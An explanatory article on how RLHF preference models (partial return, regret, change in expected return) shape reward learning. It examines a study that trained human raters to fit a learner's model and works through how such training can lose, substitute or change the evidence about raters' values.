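# Does training human raters to fit a preference model corrupt the evidence about their values?

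## What does it mean to make raters fit a preference model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. People compare two examples of what the system did and say which is better. A program then works out a scoring rule that would account for their answers, and the system trains to score well by that rule. Developers use the method on chatbots, simulated robots and game-playing programs.

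The method assumes a rule for how what people care about determines which of two examples they choose. People often do not follow this rule. One response is to look for a better rule. A newer proposal is to train people, or reword the question, until their answers follow the rule the program already uses. The answers then suit the program better, but whether they are also better evidence of what those people care about depends on what the training changes.

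### Learning a reward function from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number, the reward, after each step it takes. Training pushes the agent towards behaviour with a high total reward. The rule that assigns the rewards is called the reward function, and for many tasks nobody can write a good one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A simple score computed from the robot's sensors will often reward behaviour that isn't what its designers wanted.

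Their alternative was to have people compare examples of the agent's behaviour. The program picks out pairs of trajectory segments, which in this work were clips one or two seconds long. A rater says which clip is better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them, and the program discards the pairs that raters decline. Each recorded answer is a label. A neural network, the learner, assigns a reward to every step and adjusts those rewards until they account for the labels. Meanwhile, the agent trains on the predicted rewards, which produces new clips to compare. Raters took three to five seconds over a typical pair, and between half an hour and five hours of their time was enough for the agent to learn most of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games tested.

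Inferring rewards from labels requires an assumption, because the learner never observes the rater's values. The assumption is that the rater has a hidden reward function, which assigns a number to every step, and that a fixed rule, the preference model, generates the labels from those numbers. Given this rule, any candidate reward function implies a probability for each label. The learner selects the candidate that makes the observed labels most probable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as fitting a binary logit, a standard statistical model of choice, with clips as the alternatives.

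Nearly all preference models share one outer form. They give each segment a score and pass the difference in scores through a logistic curve:

$$P(A \succ B) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B)\big), \qquad \text{logistic}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $A \succ B$ means that the rater picks A over B. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 2 for A gives 0.88, and a lead of 5 gives 0.99. The formula is called Bradley–Terry in statistics and Luce–Shepard in psychology. Christiano and colleagues compare it to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. The formula allows for mistakes by raters but makes them less likely as the gap widens. Real people also make mistakes on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random.

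### Three ways to score a segment

The logistic rule leaves open what the score is. The commonest answer is the partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the segment:

$$\text{score}(\sigma) = \sum_t r_t$$

where $\sigma$ is the segment and $r_t$ the reward at step $t$. Christiano and colleagues used it, and Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, a paper on a new training algorithm, note that most of the literature has assumed it since. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) also sums predicted rewards over a trajectory and applies the logistic rule to the difference.

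Partial return doesn't count anything that happens after a clip ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight at the wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, the car scrapes the wall but avoids a crash. The scrape lowers the second clip's partial return, but the crash happens too late to lower the first's, so partial return favours the car that is about to crash.

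They proposed scoring segments by regret. This takes two further quantities. $V^*(s)$ is the largest total reward the agent can expect to collect from state $s$ onwards if it acts as well as possible. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same total if the agent first takes action $a$. The difference is what that action gave away, and regret adds up these losses:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

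The score is negative regret, so a segment scores 0 if every action in it is the best possible and below 0 otherwise. The score describes raters' choices only if they can recognise good decisions, which is a demanding assumption when they know little about the task.

A third score, the change in expected return, compares the rater's prospects before and after. It takes the reward inside the segment, adds the best total still available at the end, and subtracts the best total that was available at the start:

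$$\Delta(\sigma) = \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big] - V^*(s_{\text{start}})$$

When every action has one fixed result, this equals regret with its sign reversed, and the two models predict the same choices. Their predictions can differ when results depend on chance. A winning lottery ticket improves the buyer's prospects even though buying it was a bad decision, and regret measures only the decision.

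### The coins and the goal

A small example shows how much the scores can differ. It adapts a delivery game that *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) used with human subjects. A vehicle moves around a grid. Each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 point and can be taken once, and reaching the goal adds 50 points and ends the task. The vehicle starts 5 moves from the goal, with no coin on a direct route, so its highest possible total is 50 − 5 = 45, which it gets by driving straight there.

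A rater sees two segments of three moves each. In A, the vehicle collects two coins and ends 6 moves from the goal. In B, it collects nothing and ends 2 moves away.

| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Best total still available at the end | 50 − 6 = 44 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Change in expected return | −1 + 44 − 45 = −2 | −3 + 48 − 45 = 0 |
| Regret | 2 | 0 |

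With the same reward function, A leads by 2 on partial return and B leads by 2 on regret. The rater should therefore pick A with probability 0.88 under the partial return model, but B with the same probability under the regret model.

Now suppose that the raters choose as the regret model predicts, and 88% of their labels favour B, but the learner assumes partial return. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the learner only has to estimate the rewards for a move, a coin and the goal. Both segments contain three moves and neither reaches the goal, so neither of those rewards affects the comparison. The learner can therefore only attribute the preference for B to A's two coins. If a coin is worth $c$, the partial return model puts the chance of choosing A at logistic(2$c$), and the value of $c$ that best fits the labels is −1, although a coin is actually worth +1 to the raters.

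The opposite error is also possible. Raters who really do count only what happens inside the clip will choose A 88% of the time. A learner that assumes regret will interpret those choices as a willingness to accept a detour of four extra moves for two coins. If it holds the other numbers fixed, it must infer that a coin is worth 3.

### How much a wrong model matters

This mismatch is called misspecification, because the learner assumes one way of choosing and people use another. Some of it is unavoidable. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which concerns the neighbouring problem of inferring goals from actions, argues that psychology can make models of human behaviour more accurate but never completely accurate. It therefore matters how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the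 Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that one can construct small biases in behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

The coin example also makes the practical damage look worse than it often is, because its learner could set only three reward values. Most learners can assign any number to any step in any place, so they can explain the labels better by giving a lower number to each step that leads away from the goal. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) showed that when labels follow regret and such a learner assumes partial return, it learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which is each step's regret with the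 sign reversed. An agent that treats a perfect copy of those numbers as its reward still behaves optimally. With an imperfect copy, the agent can pick up an arbitrary tendency to end the task early or to avoid ending it, but on average over many runs, treating the numbers as reward was not ruinous. That may be why partial return has worked so well in practice.

Good behaviour is a weaker result than knowing what people value, however. The learned numbers measure how good each step is given where the goal happens to be. If the goal moved to another corner, they would be wrong, but "a coin is worth 1 and the goal is worth 50" would still be right. The mistake is acceptable to someone who wants an agent that drives well on this map, but not to someone who wants to know what the raters care about.

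### Why multi-step behaviour is the hard case

The two models differ in how they treat what a clip leaves out. If both segments in the example continued to the goal by the shortest route, A would total 43 and B 45, so partial return would favour B by 2 points, just as regret does. According to Knox and colleagues, the two models make the same predictions if both segments start in the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no chance.

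Ordinary chatbot training hides the disagreement for a different reason. A rater compares complete replies to one prompt, each reply counts as a single action, and the developer trains the chatbot as if nothing came after the reply. Under either model, the learner gets one number per reply, and the best reply has the highest number. Knox and colleagues point out that the calculation is identical and only the meaning of the number changes.

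Neither way of avoiding the problem is available when people judge pieces of a longer activity. In chess, players receive no reward until the game ends, so every clip from the middle of a game has the same partial return. By that measure, a player who blunders away their queen does no worse than one who captures the opponent's. The same is true of any task where the aim is to finish quickly, because every clip of a given length receives the same time penalty.

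Language models increasingly do this kind of work. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a test of how well automated judges can compare trajectories of 2 to 64 turns from tool-using agents. AI judges supplied most of the test's labels, and people audited a sample. Long trajectories are tiring to compare, and Assmus and colleagues observe that nobody can easily compare hours-long recordings of driving. That is a good reason to show raters short segments, but the choice of preference model matters most for short segments cut from the middle of a task.

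### Changing the learner or changing the raters

The more obvious of the two ways to close the gap is to change the learner's model so that it describes people better. One such change replaces partial return with regret, which was a better fit for the labels that Knox and colleagues collected. Assmus and colleagues object that a rater who does not know the best way to do a task cannot estimate regret. In their own model, the rater judges a clip by the reward inside it plus a rough guess of how the agent on screen would carry on from there. That is easier to guess than what a perfect agent would do, and the model still explains why people favour a vehicle that is getting closer to its goal.

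The other remedy keeps the learner's model and tries to make the raters fit it. Knox and colleagues had suspected that people can judge either the quality of a decision or the desirability of its outcome, and that training or interface design could push them towards one or the other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then tried showing raters computed scores, teaching them a preference model and rewording the question. They give two reasons for this approach. The first is that no model will describe people perfectly, because individuals differ and many influences on their choices are hard to model. The second is that a designer may prefer a less accurate model if it allows simpler algorithms, needs fewer labels or comes with mathematical guarantees.

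In the coin example, the learner assumes partial return, but raters given no instructions choose B. Under the second remedy, the designer asks them to consider only what the vehicle gains and loses during the clip. They then choose A 88% of the time, and the learner's best estimate for a coin moves from −1 to the correct value, +1. The raters' views about coins and the goal have not changed, but they are now answering the question the learner was built to interpret.

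The central claim made for training raters to fit a preference model is that it changes only how they turn their values into labels, not the values themselves. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that their approach "does not seek to alter the human's unobserved reward function". If that is right, the training is about as harmless as asking someone to give a temperature in Celsius.

Training raters to fit a preference model could corrupt the evidence about their values in two ways. It could change the values themselves. For example, a rater who spends an hour adding up coins and moves may come to care more about coins. Or the rater's values may stay the same while the rater learns which answer the designer counts as correct, so the labels express the designer's judgment instead of the rater's values.

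The claim that training changes only how raters express their reward function, and not the function itself, could also be empty if they had no settled reward function to begin with. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant, and sometimes answer without having one. But they expect raters to have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better than another, and they suggest checking whether a preference lasts over time, stays the same when the question is reworded and predicts what the person does. People probably know what they want when driving to a goal for points, but may not when judging whether a reply on a contested political question is appropriate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues themselves accept that the judgments used in RLHF are better understood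 as survey measurements than as observations of stable preferences, which fits poorly with a claim that assumes a fixed reward function.

The labels alone cannot show why a rater chose A. The usual measure of success is fit, meaning how well the preference model predicts the labels after the intervention. One rater may pick A because the instructions say to count only the clip, another because they have grown fond of coins, and a third, who never had a view, because the training rewarded that answer. All three can choose A 88% of the time, and the partial return model fits them equally well.

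## What did the experiments change in the raters, and what could they not show?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran three experiments and two follow-ups in which people recruited online judged clips from simple computer games. Labels alone cannot show why a rater chose one clip over another, so the evidence has to come from what the raters went through and what they reported afterwards. The study's appendices describe both in detail.

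### A game with known values

Every rater first learned the delivery game that the example of the coins and the goal was based on. The full game gives the same points for moves, coins and the destination, but it has more hazards. A move onto brick subtracts 2 points instead of 1, a roadblock subtracts 1, and hitting a sheep subtracts 50 and ends the game. Raters drove the vehicle on practice maps that taught one or two of these rules at a time. They then compared pairs of clips, most of them three moves long.

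The reward function in this study was a set of points that the researchers chose and taught to all the raters, including the control groups. The learner saw only the labels, but the researchers knew the reward function and could check the labels against it, which nobody can do in ordinary RLHF.

The researchers measured fit by giving the target preference model the true points, removing its randomness so that it always picked the higher-scoring clip, and counting the labels it predicted correctly. They measured recovery by having the learner infer a reward function from the labels, working out the best way to play under that function, and scoring that play with the true points. Random moves score 0, perfect play scores 1, and anything above 0.9 counts as near-optimal. This test measures only how well the learner drives, so a learner could pass it with the wrong value for a coin.

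### Three interventions and two follow-ups

In the first experiment, one group of raters saw each clip's partial return next to it, another saw its regret under the name "opportunity cost", and a control group saw only the clips. All three groups answered the question "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told them to use the scores. A designer needs the true reward function to compute these scores, so the researchers treat this experiment as a proof of concept.

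In the second experiment, raters learned to calculate one of the scores and choose by it, then labelled clips with no scores on the screen. A follow-up gave raters the same training in the delivery game but collected their labels in a spaceship game with different points. In the third experiment, only the wording of the question changed. Its follow-up repeated the rewording on a map with tunnels that send the vehicle to a random place. On that map, regret and change in expected return no longer make the same predictions.

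The table shows the share of labels that the target model predicted, and whether the learner recovered a better reward function from those labels than from the control group's. The researchers judged recovery by comparing performance curves, without a statistical test.

| Intervention | Target model | Raters (intervention / control) | Control labels predicted | Intervention labels predicted | Recovery against control |
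|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores shown | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Scores shown | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
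| Rewording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Rewording | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| Rewording, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| Rewording, random tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

Wherever the researchers compared the two models, the regret model predicted more of the labels from the control group, which received no intervention, than the partial return model did. The partial return model's predictions therefore had more room to improve, and training people to follow that model meant moving them further from how they answered on their own.

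Most of these groups are small. In the training experiment, ten people supplied 50 labels each, and the significance tests treat every label as an independent observation. But each person's habits will affect all 50 of their labels, so the tests overstate how confident we can be that another ten people would behave the same way.

The experiment with scores on the screen had larger groups, but they judged different clips, which made the comparison less even. Pairs in which one clip ends the game early made up 1,173 of the 2,532 pairs in the partial return group and 375 of the 1,793 in the control group. Partial return gives a very clear answer when only one clip reaches the destination. If the percentages pool all the pairs, as the reward learning did, some of the rise from 48.6% to 75.3% may come from the partial return group having more easy pairs.

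### What the trained raters practised

Training for partial return centred on the phrase "score so far". Raters learned how to add up this score and calculated it for three clips, with feedback on their sums. They labelled six pairs without guidance. Then they learned that the better path is the one with the higher score so far, followed a worked example and labelled six more pairs. After each answer, the program showed whether it was right and why. Next, they were told how not to choose, for example by picking a path because the van looked likely to score more later. Finally, they labelled another six pairs, again with feedback.

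The regret trainees went through the same steps with a different quantity, the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the vehicle could still earn. Their instructions warned them against picking a path just because its score so far was higher. Both groups practised on the same pairs, and the researchers had included some on which the two models disagree, so that the right answer for one group was wrong for the other.

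The groups also answered different questions when they labeled the paths. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the raters trained on partial return saw "which path has the highest score so far?" No group received the training and then the neutral question, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the training from that of the wording.

The trainees' version is probably no longer a preference question. It has one correct answer for anyone who knows the points, and a rater should give that answer whether they think the score so far is a poor guide to driving or an excellent one. Consistent with this, out of 500 pairs, the control group answered "can't tell" 27 times and the partial return trainees 3 times.

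In the delivery game, this does little harm, since the researchers supplied the points and wanted to see whether the learner could recover them. A developer collecting labels on an AI system's work usually has no table of points, so "score" has to mean something else. The labels still depend on the raters' values if raters work out the score from their own sense of what matters, but if the developer has taught them what earns points, the labels depend on the developer's judgment instead, which is substitution. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect that people may find partial return hard to grasp when judging language model output, and they tested rewording partly for that reason.

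In a survey, the researchers also reminded the trainees that the better path was "always" the one with the higher score and asked how often they had agreed, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The regret trainees averaged 6.3 and the partial return trainees 4.2, close to the middle of the scale. In the follow-up with the spaceship, the averages were 6.6 and 4.8.

In the spaceship game, raters who agreed more with their rule did not follow it more closely. Partial return predicted 86.3% of the labels from people who had learned that rule, though they only partly accepted it. The regret trainees accepted their rule almost completely, yet regret predicted their labels no better than it predicted the control group's. They found it harder to concentrate than the partial return trainees did and rated themselves worse at working out the score, so the researchers attributed the failure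 to fatigue. A preference model can therefore fit labels well because raters are following an instruction, whether or not they agree with it.

The partial return labels also show signs of lost information. The researchers plotted how raters' choices varied with the score inside the clip and with the change in the vehicle's prospects, meaning how much better or worse placed it was at the end. Both affected choices in the control groups, but prospects had much less influence among raters who had seen or learned partial return. Labels like these suit a learning algorithm that assumes partial return, but a rater who cares about where the vehicle is heading has lost a way to express it. The researchers suggest that designers could collect several datasets, each following a different preference model, to recover what any one of them leaves out.

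### Changing only the question

Raters in the rewording experiment learned the game but were not taught a rule for choosing between paths. The researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to move raters towards partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to move them towards regret. The researchers had drafted several candidate questions and chose these two by voting among themselves.

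With the partial return wording, the share of labels that matched the model's predictions rose by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 22 for training. Wording may thus account for a good part of the training effect, although the two experiments used different people and different questions. "Immediate outcomes" lets raters decide what makes an outcome better, so it is closer to a real preference question than "score so far". The plots show that the vehicle's prospects still influenced raters' choices, so the labels also reflected more of what they cared about. The regret wording did not increase the share of matching labels.

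The tunnels produced a less expected result. A vehicle far from its destination should enter a tunnel, because the random exit may bring it much closer. One that has nearly arrived should stay out, though it could enter and be lucky. Change in expected return gives credit for that luck, but regret doesn't. The researchers wrote the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to move raters towards change in expected return, but it had no significant effect in that direction. Instead, it made the labels fit regret significantly better (p < 0.05 in the main text, p < 0.01 in the appendix). The question about better decision-making, which they wrote to move raters towards regret, lowered the share of labels that regret predicted from 65.9% to 61.2%, a drop small enough to be chance.

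The researchers knew the reward function, so they could see that a question had moved people towards the wrong model. A developer who rewords the question in a real task doesn't know the reward function and would find such a shift harder to notice.

### Better fit, worse recovery

Training raters to fit a preference model is meant to help the learner recover their reward function, so fit matters only as a means to that. Training for partial return raised fit by 22 percentage points, but the learner recovered good behaviour less often from the trainees' labels than from the control group's. The paper concludes that all the training interventions led to more aligned reward functions, but its results table, which is the better guide, marks partial-return training as having the opposite effect.

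The researchers attribute the failure to information missing from the clips. If the learner adds 2 points to the value of every move, two clips of three moves each both gain 6 points, so the difference between them stays the same and the partial return model predicts the same labels. But a move whose true value is −1 now appears to be worth 1, so an agent trained on these values would drive around forever instead of finishing. To expose the error, raters have to compare clips of different lengths, because the mistake adds only 4 points to a clip that reaches the destination in two moves but 6 to a clip of three moves.

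Only 72 of the 500 pairs included a clip that ended early, because the researchers had generated the clips from random moves to imitate ordinary data collection. To test their explanation, they added 50 pairs in which one vehicle reaches the destination early and the other doesn't, and recovery improved for every group. But the partial return model labelled those 50 pairs using the true points, and no person judged them. A developer without access to the true points would have to show raters more clips of this kind and hope that they answered as the model predicts.

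The learner's success also did not always depend on better fit. In the spaceship game, training for regret did not raise fit, but the learner still recovered good behaviour more often from the trainees' labels. In the delivery game, a learner that assumed partial return did well with labels from people trained to follow regret. The researchers think this may be the effect Knox and colleagues found, where the wrong model still leads to good driving.

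Even when the reward function was known, improved fit did not reliably predict better recovery of it. Fit is even weaker evidence when the function is unknown, because a model can predict labels well if the raters were trained to fit it.

### Did the raters learn a rule or an answer?

The researchers expect that only a small part of the gains came from the interventions teaching people the points more thoroughly, though they accept that this effect may be mixed with the one they were testing. They argue that all the raters already knew the points well, because they had to pass a comprehension test. They add that better knowledge of the points should make labels fit every preference model better, but each group's labels fitted its own target model better than the other groups' labels fitted that model.

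The reply works well for partial return. The partial-return trainees' labels fitted partial return better and regret worse than the control group's did, which is hard to explain by a better grasp of the points. The reply is less convincing for regret, because the regret trainees' labels fitted both models better than the control group's did. The regret trainees also did far better on the comprehension checks, and the researchers removed only 1 of 11 of them, compared with 9 of 19 people in the control group. Repeatedly working out the highest possible final score is probably a good way to learn the game.

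The best evidence against substitution comes from the spaceship game, where an ordinary move loses 5 points, crossing an asteroid field loses 15 and a gold nugget adds 3. Raters trained on the delivery game followed the partial return rule under these new values more closely than untrained raters did. If the training had only taught them which outcomes the researchers liked, it should have been of little use once the points changed. But even if this result shows that raters learned a rule and not just the points, the question of substitution remains open, because they still learned the rule from the researchers.

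Some pairs of clips would test this clearly. Suppose the path in one clip crosses a brick square and an ordinary square, with a coin on each, while the path in another crosses two empty ordinary squares. In the delivery game, the totals are −1 and −2, so the clip with the coins is better. With asteroids and nuggets in place of bricks and coins, the totals are −14 and −10, so the clip with the empty squares is better. A rater who had only learned that collecting things is good would choose the wrong clip in the second game.

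The researchers report the overall share of predicted labels but not the results for pairs like these. This matters because in both games coins and nuggets are good, rough ground is bad and the destination is worth 50 points, so many pairs would have the same answer under either set of points. The follow-up also kept the rest of the training procedure, so its raters were still answering a question about the score. Still, 86.3% is high, and the most natural reading is that people had learned a procedure and applied it to new numbers. That supports the claim that a method of turning values into labels can be taught separately from the values, although the researchers supplied the values in both games.

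### Supplied values and homegrown values

Experimental economists call this kind of design induced value, a theory that Vernon Smith, one of the founders of the field, set out in 1976. An experimenter who wants to know whether an auction reveals what things are worth to people can't check the answer by selling a painting, because she doesn't know what it is worth to each bidder. Instead, she sells tokens and promises to pay whoever ends up with a particular token, say, $3. Anyone who bids $4 for it has made a mistake, and the experimenter can measure its size. Economists call the values that people bring with them homegrown values.

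The two kinds of experiment answer different questions, as *Comparing experimental auctions and real choice experiments in food choice* (Caputo, Lagoudakis and colleagues, 2023) showed by running both. The researchers used four methods to find out how much extra shoppers would pay for cage-free eggs. Three methods gave average premiums between 28 and 39 cents, and the fourth, in which a random draw sets the price, gave 66 cents. The egg results could not show which figure was right, because nobody knew what the eggs were worth to those shoppers. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with coloured tokens of known value, and concluded that the fourth method was the least accurate.

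Their token experiment also shows how often people err even when they can look up the value of every token in a table throughout. Under the most accurate method, participants made the most profitable choice 81% of the time, and only 56% of them did so in all four rounds. The delivery game's control groups may likewise have departed from both preference models by mistake, rather than because they held hidden values.

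Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues supplied the values their raters were meant to use, but with weaker incentives than Smith recommended. Smith thought that telling people to imagine making a profit would create "weak, erratic" motives, as Gneezy quotes him in *Experimental methods*, and wanted experimenters to pay cash according to performance. In the training experiment, a coin in the game was worth one point and no money. Raters received $7.50 for completing the study, and the paper mentions no bonus for their labels.

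The researchers held the raters to the supplied values mainly by excluding people. They dropped anyone who scored low on a survey or who had ever preferred a clip that ended at a sheep to one that didn't. The survey asked for the goal of the game world. It gave full credit for "To maximize profit" and none for collecting as many coins as possible or driving far to explore. The researchers removed 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the rewording experiment. They lost the record of how many they removed from the experiment with scores on the screen.

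Such a filter is reasonable when the aim is to recover a known reward function, since people who misread the game add only noise. It would be much harder to justify with homegrown values. A rater who sincerely enjoys watching the van explore would look the same as one who hadn't read the instructions, and the filter would remove both.

Auction researchers have long asked whether results with supplied (induced) values carry over to values people already hold, and the answers are mixed. Rutstrom (1998) found that auction types that are equivalent in theory drew different bids for an object people valued for themselves, in line with earlier results from induced values. Rosato and Tymula found that people departed from truthful bidding in both settings, but overbid more with induced values. An experiment with induced values may therefore show that a method has an effect without giving a good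 estimate of its size.

Gneezy raises a more basic objection, that standard induced-value theory largely ignores how participants' own motives interact with those the experimenter adds. In Gneezy's view, the theory can therefore misrepresent people's behaviour when their preferences are being studied. This applies with some force to raters trained to fit a preference model, because the worry is about how a designer's rule interacts with values they already hold. But few participants in the delivery game can have had strong prior views about coins and roadblocks.

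The experiments did not test the claim that training does not change the rater's own reward function. The researchers held the reward function fixed by teaching it, and they did not measure what raters cared about before and after the training, so raters' values may have changed without the experiments detecting it. Testing the claim would require a task on which people already had opinions.

Gneezy also reports that the economist Jim Cox defends induced values on the grounds that a theory which fails in a laboratory with induced values has failed, whatever happens elsewhere. By that standard, the poor recovery after partial return training is a real problem for the method, at least with clips chosen at random. The successes are weaker evidence, because the learner was recovering points that the researchers had given the raters no more than an hour earlier.

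## How could a learner recover its own assumptions?

When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to follow partial return, the labels fitted partial return better. A sceptic could object that this was almost bound to happen. If a designer teaches raters to answer in the way the learner assumes, their labels will fit the learner's model well even if they reflect only the training. This objection is serious, but it doesn't apply to every kind of training.

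A label depends on the rater's values, on the rule the rater uses to turn values into an answer, and on the setting, which includes the clips, the question and anything else on the screen. Call these $v$, $p$ and $s$. The learner works backwards from the label with Bayes' rule:

$$P(v \mid \text{label}) \propto P(v) \times P(\text{label} \mid v, p, s)$$

The learner starts with a probability for each set of values. It multiplies each probability by the chance that someone with those values would have given the label it observes. It also observes the setting, but not $v$ or $p$.

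Training raters to fit a preference model is meant to make $p$ known. If it works, the learner has only one unknown to solve for instead of two. But a label is evidence about values only if people with different values would give it with different probabilities. If the trained rule leads everyone to the same answer, the last factor is the same for every $v$, and the learner ends up with the beliefs it started with.

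Training can make the evidence worse in four ways. The label can stop depending on something the rater cares about (loss), or it can depend on the designer's judgment instead of the rater's (substitution). Training can also change the rater's own values (value change). Finally, the designer can drop raters who don't conform, so that the remaining labels represent fewer people (selection).

### Two raters and a score sheet

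The two clips from the earlier coin-and-goal example each last three moves. In A the vehicle collects two coins and ends 6 moves from the goal, and in B it collects nothing and ends 2 moves away.

Suppose there are only two kinds of rater, and the learner starts by treating them as equally likely. The punctual rater wants the vehicle to arrive soon. She subtracts half a point for every move and gives no points for coins. The collector gives 1 point for each coin and doesn't mind how long the trip takes. Without training, the punctual rater looks at where each clip leaves the vehicle. Clip A leaves it four moves further away than clip B, so she scores A 2 points lower and picks B 88% of the time. The collector sees two coins in A and none in B, and picks A 88% of the time.

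Now a rater picks B. The probability that she is the punctual kind becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.12} = 0.88$$

A second choice of B from the same person would raise it to 0.98.

Next, the designer trains both kinds of rater to use a score sheet: subtract 1 for each move, add 1 for each coin, and ignore everything after the clip ends. A scores −1 and B scores −3. Both raters now pick A 88% of the time, whatever they think of coins or delay. If one of them picks B by mistake, the calculation is

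$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.12}{0.5 \times 0.12 + 0.5 \times 0.12} = 0.50$$

The probability was 0.50 before the label and is 0.50 after it, and it will still be 0.50 after a thousand labels.

Fit, by contrast, improves with training. In a group with equal numbers of each kind, untrained raters pick A half the time, so partial return with the designer's points predicts 50% of their labels. After training, it predicts 88%. A designer who watched only this figure would conclude that the data had greatly improved, when they had become useless for finding out what these people want.

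If the learner assumes partial return and estimates the value of a coin from the trained labels, it will still produce an answer, which will be 1, the number on the score sheet. Had the designer written 3 on the sheet, the raters would have picked A almost every time and the learner would have arrived at 3. In both cases, the learner recovers the designer's number instead of the value the raters themselves place on a coin.

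Untrained labels also pose a problem for the designer. The update to 0.88 was correct only because the learner in the example had a correct model of how each kind of rater chooses. A learner that assumed partial return would wrongly infer from the punctual rater's indifference to coins that the rater dislikes them. But someone who later works out how punctual people judge clips can reinterpret the untrained labels correctly. Labels made with the score sheet can't be reinterpreted this way because they contain no information about punctuality.

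### When the values still reach the label

Instead of supplying the points, the designer could teach raters to add up what each move and each coin is worth *to them*, and could extend both clips to the goal by the shortest route. A then takes nine moves and collects two coins, and B takes five moves and collects none. The punctual rater subtracts 4.5 points for A's moves and 2.5 for B's, so B leads by 2 and she picks it 88% of the time. The collector still compares two coins with none. One choice of B again raises the probability that the rater is the punctual one to 0.88.

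Here the training works as it should, because it sets the rule raters use to compare clips without changing their values. The learner knows that raters add up valuations over the whole trip. If each coin adds $c$ and each move subtracts $m$, A's total is higher by $2c - 4m$. This pair of clips can't determine both numbers, because a rater who disliked coins and didn't mind delay could give the same labels as the punctual rater. But a second pair, with routes of equal length and different numbers of coins, gives $c$, and the first pair then gives $m$.

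Teaching raters to follow partial return is safest on clips like these, but partial return and regret predict the same choices there, so this is also where it matters least which of the two models raters follow. The teaching may still help raters who were following neither model.

If the instruction stays the same but the clips are cut back to three moves, the punctual rater subtracts 1.5 points from each clip. The clips still differ in how far the vehicle has left to go, which mattered to her, but that distance lies outside the clip and she has learned to ignore it. She therefore picks A half the time. The evidence of her preference is lost, even though nobody has told her what a move or a coin should be worth.

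| Training | Clips | Punctual rater picks A | Collector picks A | Probability of punctual rater after one choice of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stop after three moves | 12% | 88% | 0.88 |
| Designer's score sheet | Stop after three moves | 88% | 88% | 0.50 |
| Add up own valuations | Run to the goal | 12% | 88% | 0.88 |
| Add up own valuations | Stop after three moves | 50% | 88% | 0.81 |

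The 0.81 in the last row depends on the assumption that there are only two kinds of rater, the collector and the punctual rater. The collector seldom picks B, so a choice of B is evidence against the collector, but it isn't evidence that the rater minds delay. If there were a third kind of rater who cared about neither coins nor time, no number of these labels would distinguish her from the punctual rater. Showing raters other clips could distinguish them.

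### Changed values and missing people

Value change is harder to illustrate with a formula because the formula still works. Suppose the punctual rater spends an hour adding up coins and ends up valuing each at 1 point, while she still subtracts half a point for each move. On the clips that run to the goal, A's two coins now exactly offset its four extra moves, so she picks each clip half the time. With enough varied clips, the learner would correctly recover the valuations she holds after training, which are not quite the ones she held before it.

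Whether that counts as corruption depends on why she changed. If she learned during training that coins pay for fuel, the designer would want her new answer. If she just got used to treating coins as good, the designer has measured an effect of the training.

Selection can raise the fit without changing any rater. Suppose ten untrained raters, five collectors and five punctual raters, label the short clips. Partial return with the designer's points predicts 50% of their labels. The designer then decides that people who keep choosing B haven't understood the task, and removes all five punctual raters. The fit rises to 88%, the same as with the score sheet. Every remaining label is an honest report of what a collector wants, but the dataset no longer includes any labels from the people who wanted something else.

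The size of a finished dataset may not reveal that this has happened. In the training experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced each person they excluded with someone who labelled the same pairs of clips. This was a sensible way to keep the groups comparable, but each group ended with ten raters no matter how many the researchers dropped.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from rules

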